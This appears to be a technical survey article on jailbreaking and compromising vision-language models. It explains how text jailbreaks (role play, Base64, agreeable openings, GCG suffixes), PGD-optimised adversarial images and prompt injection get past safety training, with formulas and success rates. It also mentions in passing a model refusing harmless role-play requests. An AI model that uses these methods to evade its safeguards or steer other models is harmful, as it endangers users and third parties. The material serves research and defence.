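# How the Language Model Inside a Vision-Language Model Is Compromised by Crafted Prompts and Adversarial Images

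## How a vision-language model works and what it means to compromise it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. A user can ask it how many people are in a photograph of a street, or what the total is on a scanned invoice. A typical VLM contains a large language model, the kind of network that runs text chatbots, and this language model writes the answer. Developers have usually trained the language model to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime.

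Compromising a VLM means getting it to do something its developer or honest user would not want. It may comply with a request it would normally decline, write words an attacker chose beforehand, or reveal text that should have stayed private. Text chatbots had these weaknesses before they could take in images. Images reach the language model by a separate route, and the details of that route explain much about the attacks.

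### From pixels to an answer

Suppose a user gives the model the street photograph and asks, "How many people are in this picture?" A computer stores the photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue, and the question as a string of characters. Other components must turn both into vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers, before the language model can use them.

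A tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table maps each token to a vector called an embedding. Most VLMs need two extra parts to handle the image. The first is the *vision encoder*, a network that turns the image into a set of vectors. It is usually a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each patch, taking the other patches into account. Many VLMs use the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

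The encoder's vectors do not yet fit the language model. The *connector* converts them, and it can be as simple as one matrix. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, gave the step in one line for LLaVA, an early open VLM:

H = W · Z, with Z = g(X)

Here X is the image, g the encoder, Z the encoder's vectors and W the matrix that training adjusts. The resulting vectors H are the *visual tokens*. Each has the same length as a word embedding, so the program can put them in one sequence with the question's text tokens. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), visual tokens in Qwen 2.5 VL, a model family from Alibaba, enter the sequence "like the embedding of any other token".

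The *language backbone*, which is the language model inside the VLM, reads the whole row and then does what it would do with text alone. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the program picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. For an answer made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, the probability is a product over all of them:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(aᵢ | image, question, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

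No separate stage inspects the picture before the backbone reads it, unless the operator adds one.

A picture takes up a lot of room in the row of tokens. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models from Google DeepMind that let the operator set the limit for an image anywhere from 70 to 1,120 visual tokens. The encoder works on patches of 16 by 16 pixels and the model pools the results three by three, so each visual token covers 48 by 48 pixels. A photograph 960 pixels wide and 672 high therefore takes 20 × 14 = 280 visual tokens, while the question takes perhaps ten tokens.

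Visual tokens also give an attacker more freedom than words do. Typed text is limited to the tokenizer's vocabulary, which has 262,000 entries in Gemma 4. A visual token is computed from pixels and need not match any word's embedding. *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the connector's output as a "soft prompt", a prompt made of free vectors instead of words. Pixel values also vary almost continuously, so an attacker can improve an image in many tiny steps, whereas a sentence can only change by whole tokens.

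### Frozen and retrained backbones

In 2023, developers usually built a vision-language model by joining a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model and training the connector between them. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA both used Vicuna, an open chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA, as the language model. MiniGPT-4 kept Vicuna's weights frozen, while LLaVA fine-tuned them.

Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and the encoder and trained only a single linear layer between them. Training on roughly five million captioned images took about ten hours on four graphics processors, and a second round on some 3,500 more detailed descriptions took seven minutes. LLaVA's developers also kept the encoder frozen. They first trained only the matrix W, on 595,000 captioned images, then updated W and Vicuna's weights together on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning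 about images.

Whether developers retrained the language model affects how attack results should be interpreted. MiniGPT-4 answers text-only questions with Vicuna's original weights, so if it behaves worse when given an image, the visual tokens are the likely cause. With LLaVA, the cause could be the visual tokens or the retraining, which may have weakened refusals that Vicuna had learned. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) call this loss catastrophic forgetting in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* and say it gets worse when developers retrain a larger share of the weights.

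Both models are now obsolete, but their training recipe is still in use. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) began by training only a linear adapter, with the backbone and the encoder frozen, and allowed all the weights to change in a later stage. Other developers introduce images much earlier. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pre-training as training a single model from scratch on interleaved images and text, instead of teaching it language first and adding vision afterwards. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese lab Moonshot, favours including a low proportion of images from early in training over the conventional approach of adding them late to a text backbone.

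*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a model that takes this approach with a ready-made encoder. Its developers mixed images and text from the start of pre-training, with multimodal material making up 10 to 15 per cent of the early stages. They list Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among the other recent models that take in images during base training. Nearly every layer of their model's backbone has some weights used only for text tokens and some used only for visual tokens, so the model processes a typed word and a picture of the same word with partly different weights.

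The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. The larger Gemma 4 models use an encoder of 550 million parameters, but this one uses a single matrix of 35 million parameters to project raw image patches directly into the backbone's input space. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) identifies this model and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, as the first large open-weight models to handle text, audio and images in this way. These models lack the kind of public encoder that an attacker might have studied in advance. An attack success rate measured on MiniGPT-4 in 2023 is, on its own, weak evidence about how vulnerable they are.

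### Safety training

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues the text it is given. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues explain in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that such a model follows instructions poorly and reproduces the bias and abuse in its training data. Developers correct this with further training. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions with suitable answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. *Safety training* uses these methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

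Safety training makes a model respond to a harmful request by assigning a high probability to tokens that begin a refusal and a low probability to tokens that begin a compliant answer. The model can still have the knowledge needed to comply, so an input that shifts the probabilities back far enough will make it give the compliant answer.

These methods were first developed on text, where both the harmful requests and the refusals were sentences. Developers who then added an image encoder to such a model relied on it to also refuse harmful requests that arrive as visual tokens. The visual training of 2023 did little to ensure this, because LLaVA's examples were conversations, descriptions and reasoning tasks, and MiniGPT-4's were captions and descriptions.

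By 2026 some developers also test image inputs. The Gemma team tested its models on both text and image inputs with all safety filters switched off, and reports minimal policy violations at every model size. That result covers the requests the team chose to test. Carlini and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a model can be harmless on ordinary requests and still fail on an input someone deliberately searched for.

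### Attackers and their goals

Two kinds of attacker might look for such an input. The first is a *malicious user*, who uses the model directly and wants it to break its developer's rules. A *jailbreak* is an input with which a user gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Because this user controls the entire input and doesn't need to disguise the attack, they can use an image that looks like coloured static.

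A *malicious third party* attacks someone else's conversation. An assistant that handles a person's email, web pages or documents also reads whatever strangers have put in them. If a stranger plants instructions there, this is called a *prompt injection*. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a virtual assistant that sends its user's emails to the attacker. The third party cannot choose what the user will ask, and usually needs the planted material to look ordinary.

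An attacker may want a harmful answer, a chosen output or leaked context. A harmful answer, such as instructions for a crime, is the usual aim of a jailbreak. A chosen output is text that the attacker fixed in advance, such as a false description of a picture or a command to a connected tool. Ye and colleagues write the task of producing this text as a search for the modified input x′ that minimises L(f(x′), y\*), where f is the model, y\* is the target text and L measures how far the model is from producing it. Leaked context is private material from the row of tokens, such as the developer's hidden instructions, earlier messages or a document the user has loaded.

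Safety training aims to prevent harmful answers and protects poorly against attackers' other goals. For example, "Forward this message" is an innocent request in most settings, so a model that refuses every harmful request may still obey it when it comes from a stranger.

### What the attacker knows and may change

An attacker with *white-box* access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A gradient shows, for each number in the image, how the probability of a chosen answer would change if that number increased slightly. Anyone with the hardware can do this with an open-weight model. An attacker with *black-box* access can only send inputs and see outputs, as is normal when attacking a commercial service.

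An attacker's access can also fall between these two cases, because developers reuse parts. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 open VLMs that attack researchers commonly used at the time. Four of them take their image encoder from CLIP and five from a related model, EVA-CLIP. An attacker without a VLM's full weights could still have had its image encoder on their own machine.

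Researchers often limit how far an attack may alter an image. The limit is the *perturbation budget*, written ε. If x is the original image and δ the change, the most common rule is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

which says that no pixel value may change by more than ε. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A small budget keeps the altered picture close to the original in a viewer's eyes, which is important to a third party and hardly at all to a malicious user. Carlini and colleagues, who wanted to know the worst case, let the budget be as large as necessary and measured afterwards how far the pixels had moved.

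An attack is more useful to an attacker when it can be reused. A *universal attack* is one input that works for many different harmful requests on the same model, so its maker can share a single image with people who then type their own requests. *Transfer* is the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was built on. An image can be universal on the model it was built on and still fail on all others. When an image does transfer, an attacker can use it against a black-box service by building it on an open model, where gradients are available, and trying it on the closed one.

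### Counting a success

The standard measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the attack produced a harmful answer. If a researcher tries 313 requests and the judge counts 94 successes, the ASR is 30 per cent. The judge can be a person, a keyword search, or another language model with written instructions, and the choice can change the ASR a great deal.

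Many early judges counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a score that also asks whether the answer would be of any use. A language model reads the request and the answer, writes out its reasoning, and gives three ratings. Refusal is 0 or 1. Specificity and convincingness each run from 1 to 5, and the program rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Then

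score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

A refusal therefore scores 0 whatever else the answer contains, and under the judge's instructions, an answer with no relevant content also counts as a refusal.

Suppose someone shows a VLM a parking permit and asks how to forge one, and the model gives a fairly detailed list of steps, two of which contradict each other. The judge gives 0 for refusal, 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. Rescaled to 0–1, the 4 becomes 0.75 and the 3 becomes 0.5. The score is therefore 1 × (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625, whereas a judge that looked only for refusals would have recorded the attack as a complete success.

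A score should be reported with its scale. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT*, the version in a UK government evaluation library, applies the same formula to the raw ratings but reports results from 0 to 5. The forged permit would get 3.5 there, and dividing by 5 gives 0.7 instead of 0.625, because the raw ratings start at 1. Different sets of answers can also have the same average. An average of 0.3 over a set of requests can mean that three in ten answers were fully useful, or that nearly all were vague.

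### Where an attacker can enter

Following the photograph and the question through the model again, an attacker can enter at these points:

1. **The typed prompt.** The backbone is a language model, and attacks that people devised for text chatbots need no image.
2. **The pixels, with the weights in hand.** The attacker computes gradients through the whole model and adjusts the image until the chosen answer becomes likely.
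3. **The pixels, without the target's weights.** The attacker works on a public encoder or another VLM and counts on transfer, or learns from the target's replies.
4. **The content of the picture.** The image shows the request as writing, or shows an object that completes a harmless-looking question.
5. **The decision to refuse.** An image may change how the backbone weighs a request even when nobody has optimised the pixels or written anything in them.
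6. **Material from outside.** A third party plants an image where a model will read it on an honest user's behalf.

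## Attacks through the text prompt

A language model keeps its weaknesses when it is joined to an image encoder. If a typed prompt gets a text chatbot to answer a harmful request, the same prompt may work on a VLM built on that chatbot, whatever image comes with it. By 2023 researchers had collected many such prompts and begun to ask why they worked.

### Two ways safety training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

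*Competing objectives* arise when pretraining and instruction tuning favour one answer and safety training favours another. The three usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. For example, a developer might train a cinema's chatbot never to reveal how a film ends. A customer then asks for the ending and tells the chatbot to start its reply by cheerfully agreeing to reveal it. The instruction about how to start seems harmless, so the model follows it. In ordinary text, people who have just agreed to tell a story rarely refuse in the next sentence, so the ending is now the most probable continuation.

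Wei and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 3 per cent of the plain requests, and to 22 per cent when the prompt also asked for an agreeable opening. Asking it to open with "Hello!", which does little to rule out a refusal, produced on-topic answers to 6 per cent. Instructions that forbade the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25 per cent, and the opposite instructions worked on none.

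*Mismatched generalisation* arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. The customer could write the question about the film in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. A model that learned to read Base64 in pretraining, but was never trained on examples of refusing Base64 requests, may decode the question and answer it.

A larger model can be more vulnerable to requests encoded in Base64. The attack worked on 34 per cent of requests to GPT-4, which could read the encoding, but on 3 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't. Wei and colleagues argue that scale doesn't resolve competing objectives either, because the trade-off is part of the training objective. GPT-4's training method penalises a model for drifting from its pretrained version even while it is learning to refuse.

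Their strongest attacks combined several techniques. One combination worked on 94 per cent of the requests with GPT-4 and 81 per cent with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. An attacker who picked the best method for each request would have succeeded on all 32 with either model. The human judges counted any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of quality, so these figures are probably higher than a score like StrongREJECT would give, and both models are long out of date.

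The two explanations have held up better than the numbers. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey, also applies them to multimodal models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually. Both explanations are still hypotheses, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of the models they tested, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for particular failures as still poorly understood.

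### Role play, reframing and several turns

People who write jailbreaks by hand mostly use a few general methods. In *role play*, the user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules. This relies on competing objectives, since the model can't refuse without disobeying the instruction to stay in character.

Role-play results also suggest that targeted training can block a specific kind of attack. The best-known role-play prompt in Wei and colleagues' tests worked on 97 per cent of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75 per cent with GPT-4, but on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which is over-refusal, and it remained vulnerable to the other attacks.

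In *reframing*, the user keeps the meaning of the request but changes its setting. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that reword a request and then present it as code to complete, a form to fill in or a text to continue. Other methods rewrite the request as an appeal, using techniques from research on persuasion. The harmful part of the request then looks to the model like a detail of a familiar task.

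An attack over *several turns* spreads the request across a conversation. Chen and colleagues describe one in which the user has the model invent a story, then a story told by a character inside it, and moves closer to the real aim with each question. The backbone reads the whole conversation each time it writes, including its own earlier replies, so by the last question it is continuing a text in which it has already cooperated. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) report an early case in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Claude 2 resisted their automatic attack almost completely, but complied with at least one request after an opening turn in which the user played a word-substitution game with it.

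### Why a failed search proved little

Writing prompts by hand takes time and ingenuity, so researchers also tried using programs to search for them. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA. Each method could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, but could not change the earlier conversation or the marker that opens the model's turn. An attack succeeded if the model then wrote a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

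When the added tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84 per cent of trials on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training. It succeeded in 61 per cent on LLaMA and only 8 per cent on Vicuna, the backbone of MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. GBDA succeeded in 16, 10 and 1 per cent of trials on the same three models.

These results could mean either that Vicuna's training had made it robust or that Vicuna was vulnerable but the searches were too weak to find the right tokens. To tell which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases in which they knew that a solution existed.

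The researchers began with text that nearly always leads to the same next token. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama". They then put different token sequences in front of the text, up to a million per case, and recorded what the model wrote. A few sequences changed the output. If the text before "Barack" ends with an opening bracket, for instance, the model may write a closing bracket. They chose as the target one of these rare outputs, which had a probability of about one in a million. The brute-force search had already found a sequence that produced it, so a good search method should have found one too.

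ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of the cases and GBDA 3.1 per cent. When they could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, they solved 30.6 and 9.5 per cent.

ARCA failed in 92 per cent of its trials on Vicuna. It also failed in 89 per cent of the test cases on GPT-2, even though every case had a solution. The two tasks differ, and brute force was feasible only on GPT-2, but GPT-2 should have been the easier target. Because ARCA missed most of the solutions known to exist, its failures on Vicuna do not show that no successful prompts exist.

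Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search for text prompts would make safety-trained language models produce harmful text. Their second reason was that optimised images had already made VLMs with Vicuna as their backbone produce such text, which showed that inputs that make the backbone misbehave exist, at least as vectors.

### Searching for a suffix with gradients

The better search appeared a month later. Zou and colleagues, a group that included Carlini and Nasr, called it Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a *suffix*, a string of tokens that often looks like gibberish. The program looks for the suffix s that minimises

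L(s) = −log p(target | request, s)

where the target is an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. The attack specifies only this opening and relies on the model to continue as it began. Repeating the request matters. If the target were just "Sure", the program might settle on a suffix that means "never mind, tell me a joke", which makes "Sure" likely and gets the attacker nothing.

The search is difficult because the program can only swap whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, like Gemma 4's, a ten-token suffix has about 2.6 million possible single-token changes, and checking each one means running the model.

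GCG uses gradients to shorten the list. If e is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a possible replacement, the program estimates the new loss as

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + ∇L · (e′ − e)

A single backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The program keeps the most promising tokens for each position and picks a random batch of replacements from them. It runs the model on each replacement, adopts the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process from the new suffix.

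The estimate is often poor because a gradient describes the effect of a very small step, and switching to another token is a large one. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the formula also mixes up the direction of a step with its length. Suppose the loss falls fastest along the first of two axes, with ∇L = (−1, 0). A replacement that moves the embedding by (1, 0) goes in exactly the right direction and gets an estimate of −1. One that moves it by (2, 3) goes mostly sideways but gets −2, so it ranks higher.

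Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how noisy the estimate is. They used GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, rather than to attack it. Tokens near the top of GCG's shortlist were hardly more likely to bring an improvement than those near the bottom, although the largest improvements tended to come from the top. Runs from the same starting text also ended at quite different points, a sign that the search gets stuck in local minima.

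GCG works despite this because it uses the gradient only to propose candidates, then chooses among them by their actual loss. Since the gradient does not have to be exact, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces it with a prediction that takes less compute.

Zou and colleagues' results confirmed the conjecture. GCG made Vicuna-7B, which had looked robust in June, write 88 of 100 harmful strings word for word, while GBDA managed none. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, managed 25. It chooses one position and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG tests them across the whole suffix. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 57 per cent of the strings and GBDA again on none.

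GCG can also produce a universal attack by searching for one suffix that lowers the total loss across several requests. A suffix built on 25 requests worked on 98 per cent of 100 new requests with Vicuna-7B and on 84 per cent with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### Text attacks carried over to vision-language models

All these results come from standalone language models. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether such prompts still work once the language model is part of a VLM. Their benchmark, JailBreakV-28K, contains 28,000 text-image pairs.

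Luo and colleagues started from 2,000 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and turned them into 89,940 jailbreak prompts against eight language models. They used handwritten templates, GCG, persuasion, and a small group they labelled "logic", which uses veiled wording or asks the model to reason backwards from an outcome to its cause. They judged the answers with Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, and kept the 5,000 prompts that worked on the most models. They then paired each prompt with a blank image, random noise, an unrelated photograph and a generated picture on the prompt's topic, which made 20,000 text attacks. The other 8,000 cases were image-based attacks, which put the request or its subject into the picture.

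Luo and colleagues tested all the attacks on ten open VLMs from 2023 and early 2024, again using Llama Guard as the judge. The overall attack success rate was 44 per cent. They report an average of 50.5 per cent for the text attacks, but the rates they list for each model and image average 56.5 per cent, and only the higher figure is consistent with the 44 per cent total. The image-based attacks averaged about 13 per cent, ranging from 7 per cent for generated scenes without writing to 19 per cent for scenes with writing added. No type of image-based attack exceeded 30 per cent on any model.

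The accompanying image made little difference to the text attacks. These are averages over the ten models, calculated from Luo and colleagues' results:

| Text attack | Photograph | Noise | Blank | Generated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and GCG | 56% | 58% | 59% | 59% |
| Persuasion | 29% | 34% | 36% | 37% |
| Logic | 56% | 59% | 59% | 63% |

The averages hide some exceptions. With InstructBLIP-7B, persuasion worked on 33 per cent of requests beside a photograph and 54 per cent beside noise.

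Luo and colleagues also ran the 5,000 prompts on the backbones alone, without images, and got an average attack success rate of 68.7 per cent. They conclude that VLMs inherit the weaknesses of their language models, which is right in general, though the extent varies. On Zephyr-7B alone, 75 per cent of the prompts succeeded, compared with 68 to 77 per cent on the two VLMs built on it, depending on the image. On Vicuna-7B alone, 93 per cent succeeded, compared with about 61 per cent on LLaVA-1.5-7B and about 29 per cent on InstructBLIP-7B, which both use Vicuna-7B as their backbone. Part of that gap is probably because Vicuna-7B was one of the eight models used to select the prompts. The prompts may also succeed less often on a VLM because it follows long instructions badly, even if it is no better at refusing.

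The same selection makes the benchmark weak evidence that text attacks are stronger than image-based ones, because the text prompts were the best 5,000 out of nearly 90,000 and the image-based attacks were not selected this way. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order in at least one case. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, they wrote harmful requests in a cipher, once as text and once as a sequence of pictures with a key. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the text version succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time and the visual version 40.9 per cent. Mismatched generalisation would predict this result if developers had trained their models more thoroughly to refuse disguised text than disguised pictures.

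### Adversarial text that works across images

Most of the prompts in JailBreakV-28K are readable templates, so it is not surprising that they work with any image. An optimised suffix can be more fragile. If the program searches with one particular image in the context, it may find tokens that work only with that image.

In *GhostPrompt*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to remove this dependence. They imagine an attacker who publishes a useful-looking prompt template with a hidden suffix. An honest user copies the template and adds their own picture, which the attacker has never seen. The attacker wants the model to give a fixed reply, such as "Yes" or "I'm sorry", whatever the picture shows.

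The obvious approach is to optimise the suffix on many images at once. Zeng and colleagues found that this soon stops improving, even with 1,000 images. Their own method makes the training images harder. With x for an image, δ for a change to its pixels, s for the suffix and L for the loss on the target reply, the program looks for

min over s of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, s) ]

where E is the average over images. It alternates between two steps. In one, it changes the pixels so that the current suffix works as badly as possible. In the other, it improves the suffix against those altered images. The altered images are only for training, and the finished attack is plain text.

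The program gives each position in the suffix a set of weights over the whole vocabulary and feeds the model the weighted mixture of token embeddings. Because the weights can change gradually, ordinary gradient descent works on them. At the end, the program picks the token with the largest weight at each position. GBDA uses the same kind of relaxation, but its failures in 2023 did not rule out the approach.

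Zeng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply matched the target. For the target "Yes" on everyday photographs, the suffix succeeded 64 per cent of the time on MiniGPT-4, 60 per cent on BLIP-2, 55 per cent on InstructBLIP and 36 per cent on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The best competing method on each model reached 43, 42, 38 and 33 per cent respectively, so the gain on LLaVA was small. Some of these successes might have happened without the suffix, since "Yes" is a common answer to a question about a picture. But that can't explain all of them, because the suffix also produced the unusual target "This image is in black" 57 per cent of the time on MiniGPT-4.

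The suffix also changed the model's internal state. Zeng and colleagues compared activations at the first token of the reply across many images. The activations varied from image to image with the ordinary template but formed one tight cluster with the suffix, suggesting that the image had little effect on them.

These suffixes force a chosen output, so none of the reported rates measures harmful compliance. The four models are open and date from 2023. Zeng and colleagues say the attack transfers poorly between very different architectures and still has limited performance on commercial VLMs.

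## Images optimised through the whole model

An attacker who has a VLM's weights can optimise an image instead of a text suffix. GCG uses the gradient only to choose candidate tokens, but pixel values can change gradually, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly.

### The likelihood objective

The attacker chooses a target text, made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, and looks for a change δ to the image x that makes the model likely to write it. Taking the logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum. With q for the prompt, the attacker minimises

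L(δ) = −∑ log p(aᵢ | x + δ, q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The loss is zero when the model is certain to write the target, and it rises when any token of the target becomes less likely. If a target's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is about 4.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 4.9, nearly all of it from the first token.

The attacker uses the same loss that developers use to train language models, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

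For a universal attack, the attacker adds up the loss over several requests, as with GCG. *VisInject* (2026) describes a version that averages the loss over many phrasings of the user's question, so that the image works regardless of wording. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) also describes an attack meant to force the same reply to different questions with one image.

### One step of projected gradient descent

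The usual way to minimise this loss is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which researchers first used to fool image classifiers. One step goes like this:

1. The program runs the model on the current image, the prompt and the target, and computes the loss.
2. It works backwards from the loss through the backbone, the connector and the vision encoder to the pixels. This gives a gradient for each pixel value.
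3. It moves every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. If a value has left the budget or the range from 0 to 255, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.

As a formula, with x′ for the current image, α for the size of the step and Π for the projection, the step is

x′ ← Π(x′ − α · sign(∇L))

Suppose the budget is 8, and earlier steps have raised a pixel value from 120 in the original image to 127. The gradient shows that raising it further would lower the loss. A step of 2 takes it to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. The program does this for every pixel value at once and repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times.

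The formula uses only the sign of each gradient because the budget limits each pixel value separately. Changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so it helps to change even those that have little effect.

### Teacher forcing and the first words of an answer

If an attacker lets the model write freely and compares the result with the target, gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of each token. This approach also takes one run of the model for every token.

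*Teacher forcing* avoids both problems. The program gives the model the target text and reads off the probability of each target token, as if the model had already written the earlier ones. A single run gives every term of the loss. Carlini and colleagues used this method for their image attacks.

The target text can be much shorter than the answer the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues found that once a model begins its reply with harmful text, it keeps producing such text without further control. GCG and prompts that ask for an agreeable opening rely on the same tendency, since a model is unlikely to refuse once its answer has begun to comply.

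The rule has exceptions. *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports replies that began by agreeing and then refused. In Carlini and colleagues' text experiments, Vicuna once produced an insult, said it was joking and went back to being polite. Their judge counted this as a successful attack because it only searched for listed words.

Teacher forcing can also mislead the attacker. The loss terms for later tokens are calculated as if the model had already written the earlier ones. If the first token stays unlikely, the model starts differently when it writes freely, and the good scores on later tokens don't help.

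In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They altered 200 photographs to make the model describe each one as a coconut. The loss in the first stage of their attack fell below their threshold on 47 images. When the model then generated text freely, it mentioned a coconut for 38 of those 47.

Their explanation of the gap is doubtful. They report that, after the first target token, the token for "coconut" ranked 3,488th in the vocabulary for every image, whether altered or not. A token with that rank has a probability of at most 1 in 3,488 and would add at least 8.2 to the loss, so the caption's loss could not be near zero, as they also report. The rank and the loss probably come from different computations.

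A few recent VLMs generate text by diffusion rather than from left to right. They start with an answer made entirely of masked positions and fill these in over several rounds, so the opening need not come first. *DIVA* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attacked three such models by masking random parts of the target and averaging the loss over the masked versions. The attack success rate rose from 23 to 69 per cent on LLaDA2.0-Uni and from 31 to 68 per cent on MMaDA, but only from 54 to 59 per cent on LLaDA-V. The attack also moved the harmful part of the request into the image, so the optimised pixels account for only part of the increase.

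Song and colleagues argue that diffusion models are especially vulnerable because the image influences every round, whereas in an ordinary VLM it acts only at the start. This overstates the difference, since an ordinary backbone also uses the visual tokens for every token it generates.

### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared how many different images and texts can fill the same space in the backbone's input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images. MiniGPT-4 turns any of them into 32 visual tokens. With a dictionary of 10,000 words, 32 text tokens allow only 10¹²⁸ texts.

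The attacker benefits from a usable gradient, which shows how to change all the pixel values at once so that their small effects add up. The number of possible images does not prove that images are easier to attack with. A text of about 90,000 tokens would have as many possible versions as the image and would still be hard to optimise, and most of the possible images might have the same effect on the model.

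An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the log-odds of a compliant opening were a weighted sum of the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average size of a weight were 0.001. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Moving one pixel value by 16/255 would shift them by about 0.00006, which is negligible. Moving all 150,528 values by that amount, each in the direction that helps, would shift them by

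150,528 × 16/255 × 0.001 ≈ 9.4

This multiplies the odds by about 12,600. An opening with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would become more likely than not. If the attacker instead moved each value up or down at random by the same amount, most of the effects would cancel and the log-odds would typically shift by only about 0.02.

A real VLM is not linear, so the best directions change as the image changes, and PGD recomputes them at every step. The directions don't have to be exact. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) estimates the gradient from the model's outputs instead of computing it from the weights, and reports a success rate of 83 per cent on InstructBLIP.

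### The first results

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. They started from images of random noise and used PGD to alter them so that each model would begin its reply with a chosen toxic phrase. Every attempt succeeded on all four models. Searches for adversarial text had mostly failed on Vicuna at the time, but a month later GCG narrowed the gap between text and image attacks.

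The perfect score is for a fairly narrow task. It shows that an image can force a particular phrase, but not that one image works for many requests.

Carlini and colleagues also measured how much each image had changed from the original, using the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The average was 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 0.86 for LLaVA. By these figures, the other models needed about three to four and a half times as much change as LLaVA, although the paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable.

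They leave the cause open. One possibility is the retraining of LLaVA's backbone. Another is that MiniGPT-4, unlike LLaVA, compresses the image into 32 tokens, which may remove some of what the attacker added.

Qi and colleagues found a single image that worked for many requests. They collected 66 sentences that insulted a gender, a race or humanity in general, and optimised an image to make MiniGPT-4 likely to produce them. The optimisation involved no harmful requests. They then showed the image to the model together with 40 requests in four categories, sampled ten answers to each, and checked by hand whether the answers contained the harmful material. These are the percentages that did, with budgets on the scale from 0 to 255:

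| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Harm to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Optimised image, ε = 16 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
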